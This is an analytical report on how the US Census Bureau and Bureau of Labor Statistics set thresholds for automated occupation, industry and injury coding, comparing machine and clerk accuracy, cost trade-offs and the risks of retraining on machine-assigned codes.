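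Many of the correct codes below the cutoff came from types of match that were normally the most reliable, such as those between the database phrase and the occupation answer itself. Staff tried doubling the scores of these matches, which worked better than lowering the cutoffs. In the most successful version, occupation coverage rose from 37.8% to 41.9%, while the match rate fell only from 86.11% to 85.95%. For every 1,000 answers, the program accepted 41 more codes and got about 35 more right. The added cases were therefore roughly 84% accurate, compared with 66.3% for all codes below the cutoff.

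One matching rule caused a large share of the errors. It compared the database phrase with what the Bureau called a pseudo-phrase instead of a written answer. In industry coding, this rule produced 16.6% of the accepted codes and 40% of the errors. In occupation coding, it produced only 6.5% of the accepted codes, but 40.9% of those were wrong. Gillman and Appel put its share of all occupation errors at more than 44%, which does not fit their other figures. Out of 1,000 accepted occupation codes, the rule would produce 65, of which about 27 would be wrong. At the program's overall error rate of 13.9%, there would be 139 errors in total, so the rule's share would be about a fifth.

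Staff then switched the rule off and coded the file again. For every 1,000 occupation answers, the program accepted 12 fewer codes and made 10 fewer errors, so the rule had added almost no correct codes. For industry, it accepted 39 fewer codes and made 16 fewer errors. Gillman and Appel concluded that the rule should stay for industry, because the loss of coverage without it was "unacceptably large".

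That conclusion looks doubtful once the clerks' work is included. Clerks would have to code the 39 extra answers, and at their industry error rate of 13% they would get about five wrong. Switching the rule off would still leave about 11 fewer errors in the finished file. Clerks in 1990 coded about 83 answers an hour, so the extra work would take about half an hour for every 1,000 answers. An agency could reasonably decide either way, but it would need to compare what a review costs with the harm an error does, and a coverage rate doesn't measure either of them.

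### Using old cutoffs on new data

The Bureau had hoped to save money by adding census cases to the test file for its continuing surveys. Staff first checked whether the program gave similar scores to both kinds of data. They compared census cases with 116,000 cases from the Survey of Income and Program Participation, which follows households' incomes over time.

For each code, staff used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two sets of data in the share of cases at or below any given score. They set the test so that about 10% of codes would fail by chance if the data were alike. Two thirds failed, for both industry and occupation. The probability of this happening by chance was less than one in a billion.

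A cutoff can miss its target match rate on new data even if each score is as reliable as before. Suppose the target is 85% and the cutoff is 70, and a certain code is right 95% of the time when its score is above 80 and 70% of the time when its score is between 70 and 80. If 80 of every 100 accepted census cases score above 80, the match rate is 90%, which meets the target. If only 40 of every 100 accepted survey cases score above 80, the match rate falls to 80%, which is below the target.

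Staff had planned to compare the match rates too, but only if the data passed the test on scores. The scores differed, so staff did not measure how much accuracy the old cutoffs would have lost. Gillman and Appel suggest that the data differed because people filled in the census forms themselves, often carelessly, while the survey used trained interviewers who knew how to get complete answers.

An experimental industry coder from Lawrence Technologies gave a more extreme result. This program learned from cases that already had codes. When the Bureau trained it on the survey cases and tested it on answers from a survey that followed the 1990 census, it reached 42% coverage at a target of 85%. When the Bureau trained it on the 1980 census cases and tested it on the continuing-survey cases, it could accept only 32 of 116,658 at the same target. Training on half of the survey cases and testing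 on the other half gave 52% coverage, so a test on data from the same source would have made the program look better than it was on new data.

An agency that moves an autocoder to a new survey, or changes how it collects answers, therefore needs expert-coded cases from the new source to reset the cutoffs. Coverage alone is a poor warning sign because it may stay the same while more of the accepted cases fall just above the cutoff, where errors are most common.

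### The 2000 census and the cost of automation

For the 2000 census, the program coded 59% of industry answers and 56% of occupation answers, according to the Census Bureau's *Industry, Occupation, and Class of Worker* (2005). The large rise from 1990 was in occupation coverage, which had been 37%. Thompson and colleagues give coverage as 55% and report that the program's codes disagreed with the codes used to check them in about 10% of industry cases and 13% of occupation cases.

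If those disagreement rates are right, the Bureau coded far more occupations by machine with no visible loss of accuracy. But Thompson and colleagues take the rates from a paper Gillman and Appel published in 1999, before the 2000 census. The rates also equal the error rates from the 1990 audit. They may come from tests or from the 1990 census, so they are weak evidence of the program's accuracy in 2000. Thompson and colleagues still treated them as a warning and chose lower coverage for their own autocoder to keep disagreement near 5%.

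Whether a given level of coverage is worthwhile also depends on what the program costs. Gillman's *Decision Criteria For Using Automated Coding In Survey Processing* (2002) gives survey organisations a cost model for this decision. The model covers who will develop the software, the acceptable error rate, how the agency will control errors, the share of cases the program must code, the maintenance it will need and the new resources the agency must create. Gillman treats these choices as connected because a stricter error limit, for example, usually reduces the savings.

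Lyberg and Dean had earlier described the basic condition that automation must meet to save money. Since clerks still have to code whatever the program leaves, there is a break-even level of coverage below which the combined system costs more than clerks alone. In its simplest form:

**break-even coverage = cost of the program ÷ (number of answers × cost of coding one answer by hand)**

The program coded about 20.8 million answers in the 1990 census. At 83 answers an hour, clerks would have needed about 250,000 hours to code them, or roughly 125 years of full-time work for one person. The actual saving was probably smaller, because the program coded the easier answers, which clerks would have coded faster than average.

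Suppose a survey collects 100,000 industry answers and 100,000 occupation answers a year, and the program codes 44% of the first and 14% of the second. Clerks would have 58,000 fewer answers to code, which would save about 700 hours. If the program needs a full-time specialist to maintain it, it takes more labour than it saves. Even if lower cutoffs let it code every answer, it would save only about 2,400 hours, little more than the specialist's working year. An agency might still want the program if it could not hire enough clerks, which Lyberg and Dean mention as a reason to accept coverage below the break-even point.

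## The American Community Survey: matching the quality of clerks

After the 2000 census, the U.S. Census Bureau decided that trained clerks would code the American Community Survey more efficiently than a program could. It returned to automation after its director asked staff for ways to make operations more efficient. Thompson and colleagues hoped to build an autocoder that could code both industry and occupation for 55% of cases, about the coverage of the 2000 census program, with error rates similar to the clerks'. They settled for lower coverage after testing the autocoder against clerks on the same answers.

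### The 2012 autocoder

The team started with about 2.3 million responses from the 2010 survey, which clerks had already coded. They drew 1.5 million at random to build the autocoder and kept the remaining 800,000 or so to test it.

The program splits an answer into single words, pairs of neighbouring words and the whole answer. It looks these up in 12 dictionaries, one for each of the three types in each of the four written questions. A word or pair was included if it appeared at least 30 times and clerks had given it the same code at least half of the time. A whole answer needed only 15 appearances. "WAITER IN RESTAURANT" qualified, since clerks had coded 78% of its cases as waiters and waitresses.

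Clerks often look at the employer when they code an occupation, and at the job when they code an industry. To imitate this, staff added entries that link words in the industry answers to occupation codes, and words in the occupation answers to industry codes. These entries had to meet a stricter standard, with clerks giving the same code at least 75% of the time.

Most answers match several entries, which may point to different codes. As a baseline, the team added up the percentages behind each code and chose the code with the highest sum. If "WAITER" points to waiters with 80% and the whole phrase does so with 78%, the code for waiters gets 158 points. Entries that used the answer to one item to predict the code for the other counted for less. The weights that produced the least disagreement with clerks were 0.28 for coding industry and 0.68 for coding occupation, so industry answers were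 apparently a better guide to occupation than occupation answers were to industry.

The team then replaced the sums with two logistic regressions, one for each item, to estimate the probability that a clerk would have chosen each code:

**score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))**

Each *x* is a fact about the case, such as the dictionary entry's percentage, the number of words in the answer, or whether the person is in a certain age group. Each *b* is a weight that the regression estimates from the clerks' past codes. The regression used only information that clerks could also see. A selection procedure narrowed about 150 possible inputs for each item to 101 for industry and 79 for occupation. The program codes industry first and uses the result as an input for occupation.

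Finally, staff wrote rules by hand, called hardcodes, that assign a code directly. To decide where they needed rules, they compared how often the autocoder and the clerks used each code, and looked for the largest values of this quantity:

**(autocoder's count − clerks' count)² ÷ clerks' count**

They then checked which codes the clerks had chosen instead. When the autocoder wrongly chose elementary and secondary schools, for example, clerks had most often chosen other schools (153 cases), colleges (149) or child day care (86). Subject experts commented on the difficult cases, and staff wrote rules for the common, straightforward errors. This search can miss pairs of codes that the autocoder mistakes for each other, because the counts may match even when the individual codes are wrong, as with Lyberg's carpenters and joiners.

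The table shows how often each version disagreed with clerks on the test cases.

| Coverage | Industry, baseline | Industry, regression | Industry, with rules | Occupation, baseline | Occupation, regression | Occupation, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.35% | 0.97% | 1.01% | 7.33% | 4.86% | 4.49% |
| 40% | 3.25% | 2.24% | 2.12% | 7.52% | 6.29% | 5.30% |
| 50% | 4.63% | 3.95% | 3.96% | 11.69% | 10.00% | 8.35% |
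| 60% | 6.48% | 5.65% | 5.39% | 16.39% | 15.73% | 13.43% |

The hand-written rules made little difference to industry coding but a large difference to occupation coding. At 50% coverage, they reduced occupation disagreement by about as much as the regression had, and at 60% by more than three times as much. Staff had found the errors that the rules address in the same test cases they used to measure the final rates, so the rules probably help less on new answers. The difference should be small because there were many test cases and the rules dealt with common errors.

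### The running tally

The Bureau required its clerks to keep their error rates at or below 5%, and the team first gave the autocoder the same limit. When the team accepted codes until disagreement reached about 5%, the autocoder covered roughly 56% of industry codes and 40% of occupation codes.

Thompson and colleagues doubted that this was enough to match the clerks, because many clerks probably did better than the minimum. The comparison favoured the machine, because the clerks' limit applied to all kinds of answers and the machine's limit applied only to the easier ones. It also relied on disagreement rates, which cannot show who was right.

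The team drew 1,000 industry cases and 1,000 occupation cases in which the autocoder and the clerk had disagreed, with scores across the full range. The most experienced clerks available coded them again, taking as much time as they needed. The team treated these new codes as correct and called them expert codes.

Staff gave each original code 1 point if it matched the expert's and −1 if it did not, then subtracted the clerk's points from the machine's. The difference is 2 if only the machine was right, −2 if only the clerk was right, and 0 if both were wrong. They sorted the cases from the highest score to the lowest and kept a running total of the differences. They set the cutoff where the total turned negative and stayed negative.

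Here is an invented example with 12 cases.

| Case | Score | Expert agreed with | Points | Running tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | machine | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.98 | machine | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.97 | clerk | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.96 | machine | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.95 | neither | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.93 | machine | 2 | 6 |
| 7 | 0.92 | clerk | −2 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.90 | clerk | −2 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.88 | neither | 0 | 2 |
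| 10 | 0.87 | clerk | −2 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.84 | clerk | −2 | −2 |
| 12 | 0.80 | clerk | −2 | −4 |

The tally turns negative at case 11, so the cutoff is 0.87. In the ten cases at or above the cutoff, the machine and the clerk were each right four times, so there will be six errors whichever of them codes these cases.

The team could leave out cases in which the machine and the clerk agreed, because both are then right or both are wrong, so there is no difference in accuracy. Otherwise, at a disagreement rate of 5%, staff would have had to recode about 20,000 randomly chosen cases to find 1,000 disagreements.

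The method also doesn't need the human error rate on deferred cases, which the total error formula requires. Clerks code those cases with or without the autocoder, so their errors on them cancel out in the comparison. This assumes that clerks code hard answers equally well when they no longer see many easy ones.

A cutoff chosen to match the clerks can allow more errors than a higher one. In the example, the tally peaks at case 6, where a cutoff of 0.93 would leave three fewer errors than clerks alone would make. Lowering the cutoff to 0.87 saves the clerks more work, but the machine gets none of the four added disagreements right, and errors rise to the number clerks alone would make.

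The experiment had some weaknesses. Only one expert coded each case, and the experts in the injury survey often disagreed with one another. Thompson and colleagues do not report whether the experts could see the earlier codes, which might have influenced them. They also chose the samples to cover the full range of scores. If they took similar numbers of cases from each band of scores, they should have weighted the cases to match the full file, but they mention no weights.

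Chance could also have moved the crossing point. If 300 of the 1,000 sampled cases scored above the cutoff, and the machine and the clerk were equally likely to be right in each, one of them would still be right in at least 18 more cases than the other about a third of the time.

### The cutoffs in production

For industry, the experiment supported the 56% coverage that the simple 5% limit had given. The autocoder disagreed with clerks on 4.53% of the accepted test cases. If the autocoder and the clerks were right equally often in these disagreements, each was wrong in at least half of them, so the autocoder's error rate was at least 2.3%. The rate was higher if the autocoder sometimes chose the same wrong code as the clerk.

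For occupation, the tally turned negative at about 40% coverage but stayed only slightly below zero until it dropped sharply at 43%. The team put the cutoff at 43%, where disagreement was 5.86%, and accepted a small loss of quality for the extra coverage. For every 1,000 occupation answers, this added 30 accepted codes and about four disagreements, which would mean only four more errors in the finished file even if the clerk had been right every time. Because chance affects the tally so much, the true difference may have been close to zero.

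Later accounts put the cutoff for both items at a score of 88%, although Beckhusen and colleagues also give it as 90%. An 88% cutoff is compatible with a disagreement rate of about 5% because most accepted codes score higher than the cutoff. About 13% of the occupation codes added as coverage rises from 40% to 43% disagreed with the clerks' codes, close to the 12% that a score of 88% implies. The scores near the cutoff therefore seem to have been roughly accurate estimates of the probability that a clerk would agree.

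The autocoder went into production in March 2012, and coverage in the first months was as expected. About 30% of cases received both codes and another 40% received only one. The team fixed the cutoffs rather than the coverage, so coverage could rise as the autocoder improved. It did not rise much. Beckhusen and colleagues report that the old system's final coverage was 54% for industry and 43% for occupation.

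Thompson and colleagues also suggested that staff sort the clerks' work by the codes that scored too low, so that a clerk would see many similar answers together and notice small differences between them. This might make clerks faster, but a clerk who knows that a batch contains suspected receptionists has in effect seen the machine's code. Lyberg's account of dependent verification suggests that the clerk would then be more likely to accept that code.

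### Monthly quality control

Each month, staff sample the machine-assigned codes. The sample covers all industries and occupations but includes extra cases from codes on which the machine and clerks often disagree. Experts then recode the sampled cases without seeing the machine's codes.

Staff compare each code's disagreement rate with its rate in the 2010 test file. If the disagreement rate is consistently high, analysts review the cases and look for the words that led the machine to the wrong code. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, experts then assign new codes to these words, and analysts test the changes before updating the dictionaries. In a dictionary-based system, staff can trace an error to a specific entry and correct it for every later answer.

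Sampling more cases from difficult codes makes such errors easier to find, but it distorts the estimate of the overall error rate unless staff weight the results. Suppose that 90% of the accepted codes are in easy categories with 3% errors, and 10% are in hard categories with 20% errors. The true error rate is 4.7%, but a sample divided equally between the two groups would give 11.5% without weighting.

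In a separate check on the clerks, a second clerk independently recodes a sample of each clerk's cases. Before 2012 the sample was a fixed percentage of the clerk's work. Since June 2012, three months after the autocoder went into production, the percentage has depended on how many cases the clerk codes in a month, with a minimum sample size. The Bureau gives no reason for the change, but a fixed percentage of a smaller workload might have left too few cases to judge a clerk by.

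### The 2025 language-model autocoder

The dictionaries needed constant manual maintenance and worked badly for rare or new job titles, so the Bureau and its contractors tried two designs based on large language models.

The first was semantic search. A language model converts the written answer and every entry in the Bureau's official indexes into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the program picks the entry whose numbers are most similar. This method handles misspellings well and needs little training data, but it can return a plausible wrong match. Zakrzeski and colleagues report that a version they tested on 10,449 public survey records assigned the best code for both items in 51% of cases, against 29% for the old autocoder. The comparison may understate the old autocoder's accuracy. Its 29% is almost the same as the share of people for whom it accepted both codes, so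 the figure may leave out correct codes that scored below the cutoff.

The Bureau chose the second design, which, like the 2012 autocoder, learns from clerks' codes. It uses Llama, an openly available language model from Meta, with a small set of added weights that developers train for the new task. One shared model reads all the written answers, and two output layers score every industry code and every occupation code. The model can only choose from the official lists, so it cannot invent a code. Because it reads all the answers together, "hospital" can help it choose an occupation and "registered nurse" can help it choose an industry, without the special dictionary entries that the old system needed. The new model takes about six hours to run, compared with 20 minutes for the old autocoder.

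Beckhusen and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.82 gives an error rate of about 6%, and that clerks must keep their error rate at or below 6%. They do not say whether the model's 6% applies to industry, occupation or both, or whether experts or ordinary clerks supplied the codes used to measure it. If it applies to occupation and is comparable with the earlier disagreement rates, the new model is much better than the old one. It accepts 68% of occupation codes at about 6% error, while the old autocoder disagreed with clerks on 13.43% at 60% coverage.

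It is less clear whether the new autocoder matches the clerks. It has the same percentage error limit as they do, a standard that Thompson and colleagues considered insufficient in 2012, and Beckhusen and colleagues report no test like the running tally. The autocoder can code both items for 520 of every 1,000 people. At a 6% error rate, about 31 of those 520 would have the wrong occupation code. If the clerks' error rate on these easier cases were only 3%, they would make about 16 errors. The clerks' limit has also risen from 5% to 6% since 2012, perhaps because they now receive a harder mix of cases. If so, the higher limit is a poor standard for a machine that codes the easier ones.

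The model was trained on clerks' codes from 2024, which may have caused another problem. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Changes in the Occupation Estimates of Office and Administrative Support Workers* (2025) warns that a change in coding procedures in 2024 put too many people into a catch-all category, "Office and Administrative Support Workers, All Other". The problem continued into the first months of 2025. The Bureau does not connect this with the new autocoder, but a model trained on the affected codes could have learned to overuse the same category. Comparing its answers with clerks' codes from 2024 would not reveal the mistake, because both would contain it. But the contractors trained the model further on selected cases from 2023 and on "problematic" cases, which may have corrected the mistake.

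Beckhusen and colleagues promised a methodology paper on how the Bureau built the model and how staff should maintain and retrain it. The Bureau had apparently not published it by early December 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Design and Methodology Report* (2024) mostly describes methods used up to 2021, so it can't replace that paper. The survey's published results could provide a partial check, for instance by showing whether a category suddenly grew after the Bureau changed autocoders. But in September 2026 the Insights Association's *IA Raises Concerns About Indefinite Delay of ACS Data* (2026) reported that the Bureau had postponed the release of new survey data indefinitely.

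### Could referrals to experts undo the savings?

The new autocoder can code both items for 52% of people, up from 28%, so the Bureau sends clerks about 32% fewer cases, or 500,000 fewer a year. Beckhusen and colleagues warn that a higher "referral rate" could undo this reduction.

They do not define the term, but they almost certainly mean referral to experts, because the Bureau calls its experts referralists and its coding standard lists referral rates among the results of quality control. The other possible meaning, the share of cases the machine sends to clerks, does not fit because that share fell sharply.

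A rough calculation shows how expert referrals affect the savings. Suppose a clerk's work on a case costs one unit and referring it to an expert costs three more. Before the Bureau introduced the language model, clerks handled the cases of 720 of every 1,000 people. If 180 of those cases needed an expert, the total cost was 720 + (180 × 3) = 1,260 units.

With the new model, 480 people go to clerks. If the same 180 still need an expert, the cost is 480 + 540 = 1,020 units. Clerks receive a third fewer cases, but the cost falls by only 19%. Clerks now refer 37.5% of their cases to experts, up from 25%.

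The savings disappear completely only if the number of referrals rises too. In this example, that would take 260 referrals, or 54% of the clerks' cases. This could happen if clerks who see mostly difficult answers become less willing to decide for themselves. To find out, the Bureau needs to count referrals as well as calculate the referral rate. Beckhusen and colleagues suggest improving the model on the codes that clerks refer most often. This would directly reduce the experts' work if the model can learn to code those cases accurately.

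## The US workplace injury survey: choosing the threshold by combined accuracy

In 2012 the Census Bureau looked for a threshold at which its autocoder would be about as accurate as its clerks. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics had a more ambitious goal for its survey of workplace injuries, which was to find the threshold at which its own autocoder and clerks would together produce the most accurate file.

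### Six codes for each injury

The Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses collects more than 200,000 short descriptions of injuries from employers each year. In an example from Measure, the employer gives the worker's job title as "RN". The worker was helping a patient into a wheelchair when the patient slipped, and strained their lower back trying to catch the patient. The case receives these codes:

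| Code | What it records | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | The worker's job | Registered nurse (29-1141) |
| Nature | The kind of injury | Strain (1233) |
| Part | The part of the body | Lower back (322) |
| Event | How the injury happened | Overexertion in catching (7143) |
| Source | The object or person that caused it | Patient (574) |
| Secondary source | Anything else that contributed | None |

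Coders in state and regional offices choose from thousands of codes and often have to call employers whose descriptions leave out something important. Kaplan (2021) describes this work in *Note to Reviewer* as background to a planned experiment with machine-suggested codes. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, people assigned every code before the 2014 survey. Oh (2024) reports in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* that the Bureau at first used its autocoder only to review codes people had assigned.

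That autocoder consisted of five logistic regressions, one for each code except secondary source. The occupation model used the words in the job title, pairs of neighbouring words, the employer's name and industry, and four-letter fragments of words. Fragments help with misspellings, but they can be ambiguous. "Lansaper", one of Oh's examples, shares "aper" with both "landscaper" and "newspaper".

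In 2017 Measure proposed a neural network to replace the regressions. It converts the letters of each word into a list of numbers, and after training, "nurse", "Nurses" and "RN" have similar lists. It then processes the words of each answer in both directions, because their order can change the meaning, as in Oh's example of "A man fell on a car" and "A car fell on a man". For each of the six codes, the network gives extra weight to the most relevant words and estimates a probability for every possible value. One network predicts all six codes, so patterns it learns for one can help with another.

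### People and machines against the gold standard

For the Bureau's gold standard, experts recoded 1,000 cases from the 2011 survey. These cases already had codes from the ordinary human process, which then used no autocoder but included automatic consistency checks and reviews at state and national level. Measure kept the cases out of the training data and then ran both autocoders on them.

| Code | Human process | Logistic regression | Neural network |
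|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Nature | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Part | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | – | 85.0% |

Averaged over the tasks, the network made 39% fewer errors than the human process and 24% fewer than the regressions.

Both autocoders were trained mostly on codes assigned by people, yet they were more accurate than the people. This can happen when people's mistakes are scattered. If clerks code 100 similar descriptions and get 70 right, with the other 30 spread over several wrong codes, a model can learn the most common answer and give it every time. The model has no such advantage where most clerks make the same mistake.

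Many of the human errors were confusions between closely related codes. When Measure compared only the first two digits, people coded 83.4% of occupations correctly and the network coded 90.2%. Human accuracy on events rose from 52.4% to 82.1%, slightly above the regression's 81.4%. The regression's lead on events came from fine distinctions, so it would not have helped a user who needs only broad groups.

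The comparison may also understate the accuracy of the human process. A clerk who had called the employer might have known details missing from the written description the experts used. And because the experts often disagreed with one another, a competent expert would probably have defended some of the codes counted as errors.

### Trying every threshold

Since each gold-standard case has a human code, a machine code and an expert code, staff can work out what any threshold would have produced without coding anything again. Measure describes the procedure:

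1. Choose a threshold between 0% and 100%.
2. For each case, take the machine's code if its score is above the threshold, and the human code otherwise.
3. Compare the resulting codes with the gold standard.
4. Repeat this for every threshold, and keep the one that gives the best result.

If the best result means the most correct codes, the quantity to maximise is:

**combined accuracy = (correct machine codes above the threshold + correct human codes below it) ÷ all cases**

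The invented example below has 1,000 cases. The threshold drops with each row, which moves another group of cases from people to the machine. The running tally is again the machine's wins minus the people's, and each win here counts as one point.

| Threshold | Cases added | Machine right | People right | Running tally | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People code everything | – | – | – | 0 | 83.0% |
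| 0.95 | 400 | 388 | 376 | 12 | 84.2% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 180 | 172 | 20 | 85.0% |
| 0.70 | 150 | 117 | 120 | 17 | 84.7% |
| 0.50 | 150 | 90 | 107 | 0 | 83.0% |
| Machine codes everything | 100 | 30 | 55 | −25 | 80.5% |

People working alone get 830 codes right. At any threshold, the number of correct codes in the finished file is 830 plus the tally, so combined accuracy is highest at a threshold of 0.85, where the tally peaks. The Census Bureau's 2012 method would lower the threshold to 0.50, where the tally returns to zero and the file is only as accurate as all-human coding. Compared with a threshold of 0.85, that would mean 300 fewer reviews but 20 more errors.

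The machine in this example is less accurate than people overall, but using it for the 600 cases with the highest scores improves the file because it is more accurate than people on those cases. Lowering the threshold further would help only if the machine is also more accurate than people on the cases with the next-highest scores.

In the injury survey, the neural network was more accurate than people overall, and for occupation it got about ten more cases right in every 100. A rule that only required the machine to match people's overall accuracy would therefore accept every machine code. The combined-accuracy rule would still send low-scoring cases to people if people did better on them. The best combination must have been at least 78.6% accurate on the gold-standard cases, because the network alone reached that figure and letting it code everything was one of the options tried.

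Like the Census Bureau's method, the rule assumes that clerks will do as well on low-scoring cases as they did when they coded everything. Trying many thresholds on the same 1,000 cases also favours one that did well partly by chance. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.85 gives only three more correct codes than 0.70, and another sample could easily put 0.70 ahead. A wrong choice between them would hardly affect accuracy, but it would change the clerks' workload by 150 cases in every 1,000.

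### Giving rare codes equal weight

According to UNECE's *Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2021), a United Nations report on work by national statistical offices, the Bureau actually chose its thresholds to maximise a measure called macro-F1. The calculation starts with two figures for each code. Precision is the share of cases given the code that really belong to it, and recall is the share of cases belonging to the code that receive it. The F1 score combines them:

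**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over all codes, so a code with five cases counts as much as one with 500.

Suppose ten of the 1,000 injured workers are tree trimmers, and the final file gives that code to four people, three of them correctly. Precision is 75%, recall is 30%, and F1 is about 43%. The seven missing tree trimmers reduce overall accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, but anyone using the file to study injuries among tree trimmers would miss most of the cases. If clerks recognise rare jobs better than the machine, maximising macro-F1 will tend to raise the threshold and send more of these cases to clerks.

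The drawback is that macro-F1 depends heavily on codes with very few cases. If only one gold-standard case belongs to a code, recall for that code is either zero or 100%. Measure warns that the two-digit macro-F1 scores are "quite noisy" for this reason. At that level, the regression had a higher macro-F1 for occupation than the network (86.2% versus 81.0%), although the network assigned more codes correctly. The detailed occupation list has many more codes for the same 1,000 cases, so a threshold chosen by macro-F1 could depend on a few unusual jobs.

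### Average error and error at the threshold

The Census Bureau's 2025 language model, which had a threshold of 0.82 and an average error rate of about 6%, illustrates how far the error rate near a threshold may exceed the average. Suppose its scores are calibrated, so that answers with a score of 0.82 are right 82% of the time. The invented figures below would then give the same average error rate for 1,000 accepted codes.

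| Score | Accepted codes | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.95 | 260 | 5% | 13 |
| 0.90 | 190 | 10% | 19 |
| 0.85 | 100 | 15% | 15 |
| 0.82 | 50 | 18% | 9 |
| All | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |

Codes just above the threshold are wrong three times as often as the average accepted code.

To judge the threshold, the agency needs to know how often clerks would miscode the same borderline cases. If they would miscode 12% of the 150 cases in the two lowest groups, they would make 18 errors, compared with the machine's 24. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would then remove six errors but require 150 reviews. If clerks would miscode 25% of those cases, the agency should leave them to the machine and could probably lower the threshold further. When scores are calibrated, combined accuracy is normally highest with the threshold at the score where the machine's expected error rate,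 one minus the score, equals the clerks' error rate on cases with that score.

Measure reports that the injury autocoder's scores were close to its true probabilities of being right. The Bureau's procedure would work even if they were not, because it uses the scores only to rank the cases and counts correct codes against the gold standard. If codes with a score of 0.82 were wrong 30% of the time, instead of the 18% that score implies, the Bureau would see this in the count.

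### The shares coded automatically

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025) gives the machine's share of each code:

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part | Event | Source | Secondary source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2015 | 60% | 42% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 14% | 25% | 0% |
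| 2017 | 77% | 70% | 68% | 46% | 46% | 0% |
| 2018 | 86% | 94% | 93% | 59% | 74% | 0% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 73% | 71% | 91% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 66% | 50% | 73% |
| 2021 | 81% | 95% | 91% | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 81% | 84% | 79% |

The shares for nature and part rose sharply in 2018, when the Bureau began to use a neural network like Measure's. In 2021 the Bureau switched to a model pretrained on a large collection of general text, which it then trained on injury cases. The shares for event and source then rose above 90% for the first time.

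The early shares reflect caution as well as the threshold rule. The machine assigned no event codes in 2015, although the regression was almost nine percentage points more accurate than the human process on the gold standard. Measure advised other agencies to "move slowly" and keep people involved in case something unexpected happened.

In an interview for Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019), Measure said that the machine was assigning roughly 85% of the primary codes. Staff were using the time saved to contact companies that had not yet responded and to review codes. This may have improved the survey in ways that coding accuracy doesn't measure, since a better autocoder cannot replace a missing response.

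The Bureau's table does not explain why all six shares fell in 2020, or why every share except occupation fell in 2023. Its other publications describe changes in those years but do not link them to the autocoder.

In 2020 the survey received a large number of COVID-19 cases. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How COVID-19 is reflected in the SOII data* reports that 390,020 of an estimated 1,176,340 private-industry cases with days away from work fell under a single code for miscellaneous viral diseases. The last figure the Bureau had published for that code was 20, in 2015. The pandemic also left fewer staff available to collect the data, according to the Bureau's *Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on Workplace Injuries and Illnesses, Compensation, Occupational Requirements*. But that problem affected the 2019 survey too, and the 2019 shares did not fall similarly.

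The Bureau of Labor Statistics comprehensively revised its injury codes for 2023, according to its *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC*. Measure had warned in 2017 that new classifications might force a return to manual coding until the Bureau had enough cases with the new codes to train on. The timing is consistent with that warning, especially as the occupation codes did not change in 2023 and the machine's share of them rose. However, that share did not fall when the Bureau adopted a new occupation list in 2019. The revisions to that list were not extensive, so the two changes may not be comparable. The cause of each fall remains undocumented.

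### Held-back samples and the next model

Measure also advised agencies to keep reassessing the autocoder on a sample of cases held back from it. Clerks code these cases regardless of the model's score, so staff can compare the clerks' codes with the model's. The gold standard alone becomes outdated as new kinds of cases appear. Its cases are from 2011, so staff can't use it to check how well a model codes COVID-19 cases.

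Held-back cases also matter for training. The file an autocoder helps to produce can be used to train its successor, and the autocoder may have assigned most of the codes in that file.

An invented job title shows how this can go wrong. In the last year of all-human coding, clerks see the title 1,000 times and correctly assign code A to 900 cases and code B to 100. A model trained on those codes gives the title code A with a score of 0.90. If the threshold is 0.85, the model assigns code A to all 1,000 cases the next year and gets 100 wrong.

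Suppose the agency then adds that year's codes to the training data. Code A now accounts for 1,900 of 2,000 cases, and the score for A rises to 0.95. After nine years of machine coding, A accounts for 9,900 of 10,000 cases and the score is 0.99. The machine is still wrong in one case in ten, but the score implies an error rate of one in 100. These errors would now pass even a much stricter threshold, and the model would appear to improve when tested against the agency's own files.

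Human review slows this process but may not stop it. Measure used 1.3 million cases from the 2011 to 2015 surveys, and the machine had assigned some of the codes in the last two. If each year supplied the same number of cases, about 17% of the occupation codes came from the machine. Measure notes that staff had reviewed the automatic codes, but Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that reviewers who can see the first code miss half of the errors. In the invented example, such a review would correct 50 of the 100 wrong codes each year. The score would then drift towards 0.95, still well above the true 0.90.

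The Bureau's 2017 accuracy figures do not have this problem, because experts coded the test cases independently. But the machine's share of the coding has grown a great deal since then, reaching 95% of the nature codes in 2022. In a survey of 200,000 cases, that would leave about 10,000 nature codes for people to assign, mostly in cases with low scores.

Training the next model only on codes assigned by people would avoid copying the machine's errors, but the training data would misrepresent the workforce. Suppose that 1,000 injured workers have the job title "driver". In 900 cases the description clearly involves a heavy truck, and the machine codes them correctly. Clerks code the other 100 and find that 60 of them drove delivery vans. Van drivers are 6% of all the drivers but 60% of the clerks' cases, so a model trained only on the clerks' codes would choose van drivers far too often when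 a description is vague. UNECE points out that hand-coded cases can supply much-needed examples of rare and difficult codes, but warns agencies not to bias the training data by adding them.

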